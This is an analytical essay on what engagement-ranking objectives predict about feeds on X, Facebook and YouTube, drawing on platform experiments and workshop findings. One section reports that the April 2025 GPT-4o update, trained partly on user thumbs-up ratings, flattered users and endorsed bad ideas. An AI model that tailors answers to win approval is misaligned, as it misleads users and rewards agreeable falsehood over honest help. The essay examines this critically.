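The 2023 experiment on X found that an algorithm can change opinions, partly by leading people to follow new accounts. But a system that only predicts the next reaction could also change opinions as a by-product, so the experiment is not evidence that X's algorithm had learned to change people.

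A deployed recommender can make a temporary change in behavior last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment in which a platform ran a short content moderation campaign meant to do some social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommender learned from the new behavior and adjusted the mix of topics in their feeds, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign ended. Although people started the change, the episode shows how hard it can be to forecast what a learning system will do, even for a company that knows the system's objective.

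### What platforms maximize

A forecast based on a system's objective can only be as good as the description of that objective. In early discussions of feeds, this was usually "clicks" or "engagement". Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, give a fuller account based on a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Some of their evidence comes from published studies and leaked documents, and some from participants' descriptions of private experiments, which outsiders cannot check. They distinguish four levels at which a company can maximize something:

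| Level | Typical measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Company goals | Daily users, revenue, how often people see rule-breaking posts | Ongoing |
| Team goals | Change in daily users, views and quality, compared with users who did not get the new features | 6–12 months |
| Decisions to launch a feature | Change in clicks, views and quality in an experiment | 1–2 weeks |
| Ranking formula | Predicted clicks and predicted quality of each post | Every time the feed loads |

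Engagement dominates the ranking formula, but companies care more about retention (whether people keep coming back), and the two can conflict. In 2012 YouTube began to reward watch time as well as clicks, and clicks fell at first while retention rose in the long run. When YouTube later demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5 percent lower after three weeks but had recovered after three months and then grew.

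Facebook ran the opposite test by removing many of the quality signals from some users' ranking. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and had about 0.4 percent more views. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. A team that relied on a two-week experiment would have chosen the feed that was worse even for the company.

The weights in the formula are informed guesses about what brings people back, not calculations of what maximizes retention. Finding the best weights by experiment would take many large, long trials. Estimating them from ordinary usage data is easier but unreliable, because people who comment a lot differ from other users in many other ways. Workshop participants did agree, as a rule of thumb, that effortful actions such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or following its author matter more for retention than quick ones.

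Platforms also add signals that have little to do with engagement. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop predicted how users would answer survey questions about individual posts. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, which means they explained about 4 percent of the variation. Even weak predictions can be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to its "worth your time" question to the ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center, says the use of surveys as recommendation signals is "far from pervasive", so the platforms at the workshop may have been ahead of the rest of the industry.

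The four levels also affect how seriously to take Russell's argument. A formula based only on the next reaction cannot plan changes in its users. But a company that keeps the ranking changes with the best results after six or twelve months selects among systems over a long period, much as Krueger and colleagues did with their copies. It could end up with a feed that changes its users even if nobody designed it to. Nobody has tested whether this happens, and a company making a few launches a month selects far more slowly than a computer running thousands of rounds.

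### Forecasts that came true

People used ranked feeds more, as the engagement objective predicted. In a 2018 Facebook test, people with a mostly chronological feed spent 3 percent less time on the platform after ten days, and the gap was still growing when the test ended. Twitter users kept on a chronological timeline since 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than other users. The pattern was similar in Meta's 2020 experiment. This was the easiest effect to predict, since platforms test whether a ranking increases use before launching it.

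Ranking for engagement could also be expected to show users more provocative posts, and Milli and colleagues found that it did on Twitter. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that the posts with the widest reach were more likely than average to be ones users considered "bad for the world".

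But the forecast was wrong for some kinds of bad content. Chronological order gave Facebook users more posts from untrustworthy sources, and the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8 percent higher in Twitter's chronological group than among users with ranking. Someone who knew only that the feeds maximized engagement would have expected the opposite. Cunningham and colleagues point out that both companies' ranked feeds used quality signals as well as engagement.

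### Where the forecast was silent or wrong

The objective did not predict which political side would gain on X. A formula based on likes, replies and reposts does not include party affiliation, and its political effect depends on who posts, who reacts and whom users follow. Forecasting that only conservative activists would gain followers in 2023 would have required knowing a great deal about X's users and whether its owner had tilted the ranking.

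The objective also did not predict what happened to attitudes on Facebook. Russell's argument implies more polarization, but Meta's experiments found no detectable change when they altered the feed. Switching a ranking off may not undo its effects, so these experiments do not cleanly refute the argument, but affective polarization also did not change when researchers switched X's algorithm on. Even with a perfect description of the formula, we could only predict which posts will rank highly. How much those posts change a reader depends on the reader, and in the simulations that effect is an assumption.

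The engagement objective led to the wrong prediction about time spent on X. If X's ranking maximized that time, any other ranking should reduce it, but time on X rose slightly in the six-month reranking experiment. Stray and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot assume every platform is on the Pareto frontier between "good for society" and "good for business", where a platform can do better on one only by doing worse on the other.

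This increase is not very surprising, given how companies choose their weights. A sum of predicted reactions is not the same as time spent, and X could easily have been using weights that served neither users nor its own revenue especially well. But the increase is weak evidence that X was forgoing much revenue, because the study did not cover phones and one of the rankings reduced time on X.

### A chatbot trained on users' ratings

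Chatbot companies also train their models on users' reactions. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users who tried the model before its release had liked it, though some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off.

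Knowing the objective would have helped predict the flattery, since people tend to rate agreeable answers higher. But it would not have shown how strong the flattery would be, because the ratings were only one of several rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compares user ratings with retention on Meta's AI assistant. A 10-percentage-point higher share of thumbs-up ratings on a user's first day was associated with 5 percent higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-down ratings was associated with 7 percent lower odds, and "love" reactions had the strongest positive link to retention. A company therefore has a reason to train on such signals. But people who already like an assistant may both rate it highly and come back, so these correlations do not show that training on ratings would keep users, or that flattery is what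 they like.

### Do weak effects vindicate engagement ranking?

Defenders of the platforms can reply that the critics' testable forecast failed. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with the old one and found no difference in general well-being. On this view, the critics were right about the effect on posts but wrong to assume a similar effect on people.

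This reply is persuasive against the most dramatic version of Russell's argument. If feeds were rapidly making people more extreme, the experiment that switched on X's algorithm should have found some increase in hostility between the parties, and it found none.

Few people turn ranking off, but this is poor evidence that they prefer it, because people rarely change any setting. A 2022 study put the share of Twitter users who opted out at between 1 and 10 percent. When Meta let users choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 percent did so, and when it hid them by default, 35 percent left them hidden.

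Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom work for platforms, write that null results "cannot be straightforwardly interpreted as meaning platforms have no effects" on broad outcomes. One reason is that experiments on individual users miss how publishers respond to ranking. Another is that a small average can hide a large effect on a few people. An average effect of 0.03 SD could mean an effect of 0.3 SD on one person in ten and none on the rest. Workshop participants disagreed about how common this is. Meta's experiment on like-minded sources found no sign of a strongly affected group.

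The experiments also did not test pure engagement ranking. When Meta ran them in 2020, Facebook's formula included quality signals, and the company had stopped boosting civic posts based on how much discussion it expected them to start among users' friends. It kept the weight on predicted comments and shares of civic posts until 2021. Facebook had introduced some of the earlier safeguards because its staff feared that engagement ranking was doing harm. The null results may therefore reflect the safeguards as much as the objective. Nobody outside the company knows how a feed without them would have affected attitudes.

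Engagement ranking may not be the best option even if it does no harm to people's politics. Platforms can usually change specific experiences more easily than broad attitudes, and some of those changes are worth making even if attitudes stay the same. In 2022, Facebook added a prediction of whether a user would dislike a post, based on signals such as clicking the X in its corner. The prevalence of viral inflammatory posts fell by 8 to 10 percent, and users were 4.3 percent more likely to say that a post led to useful political discussion.
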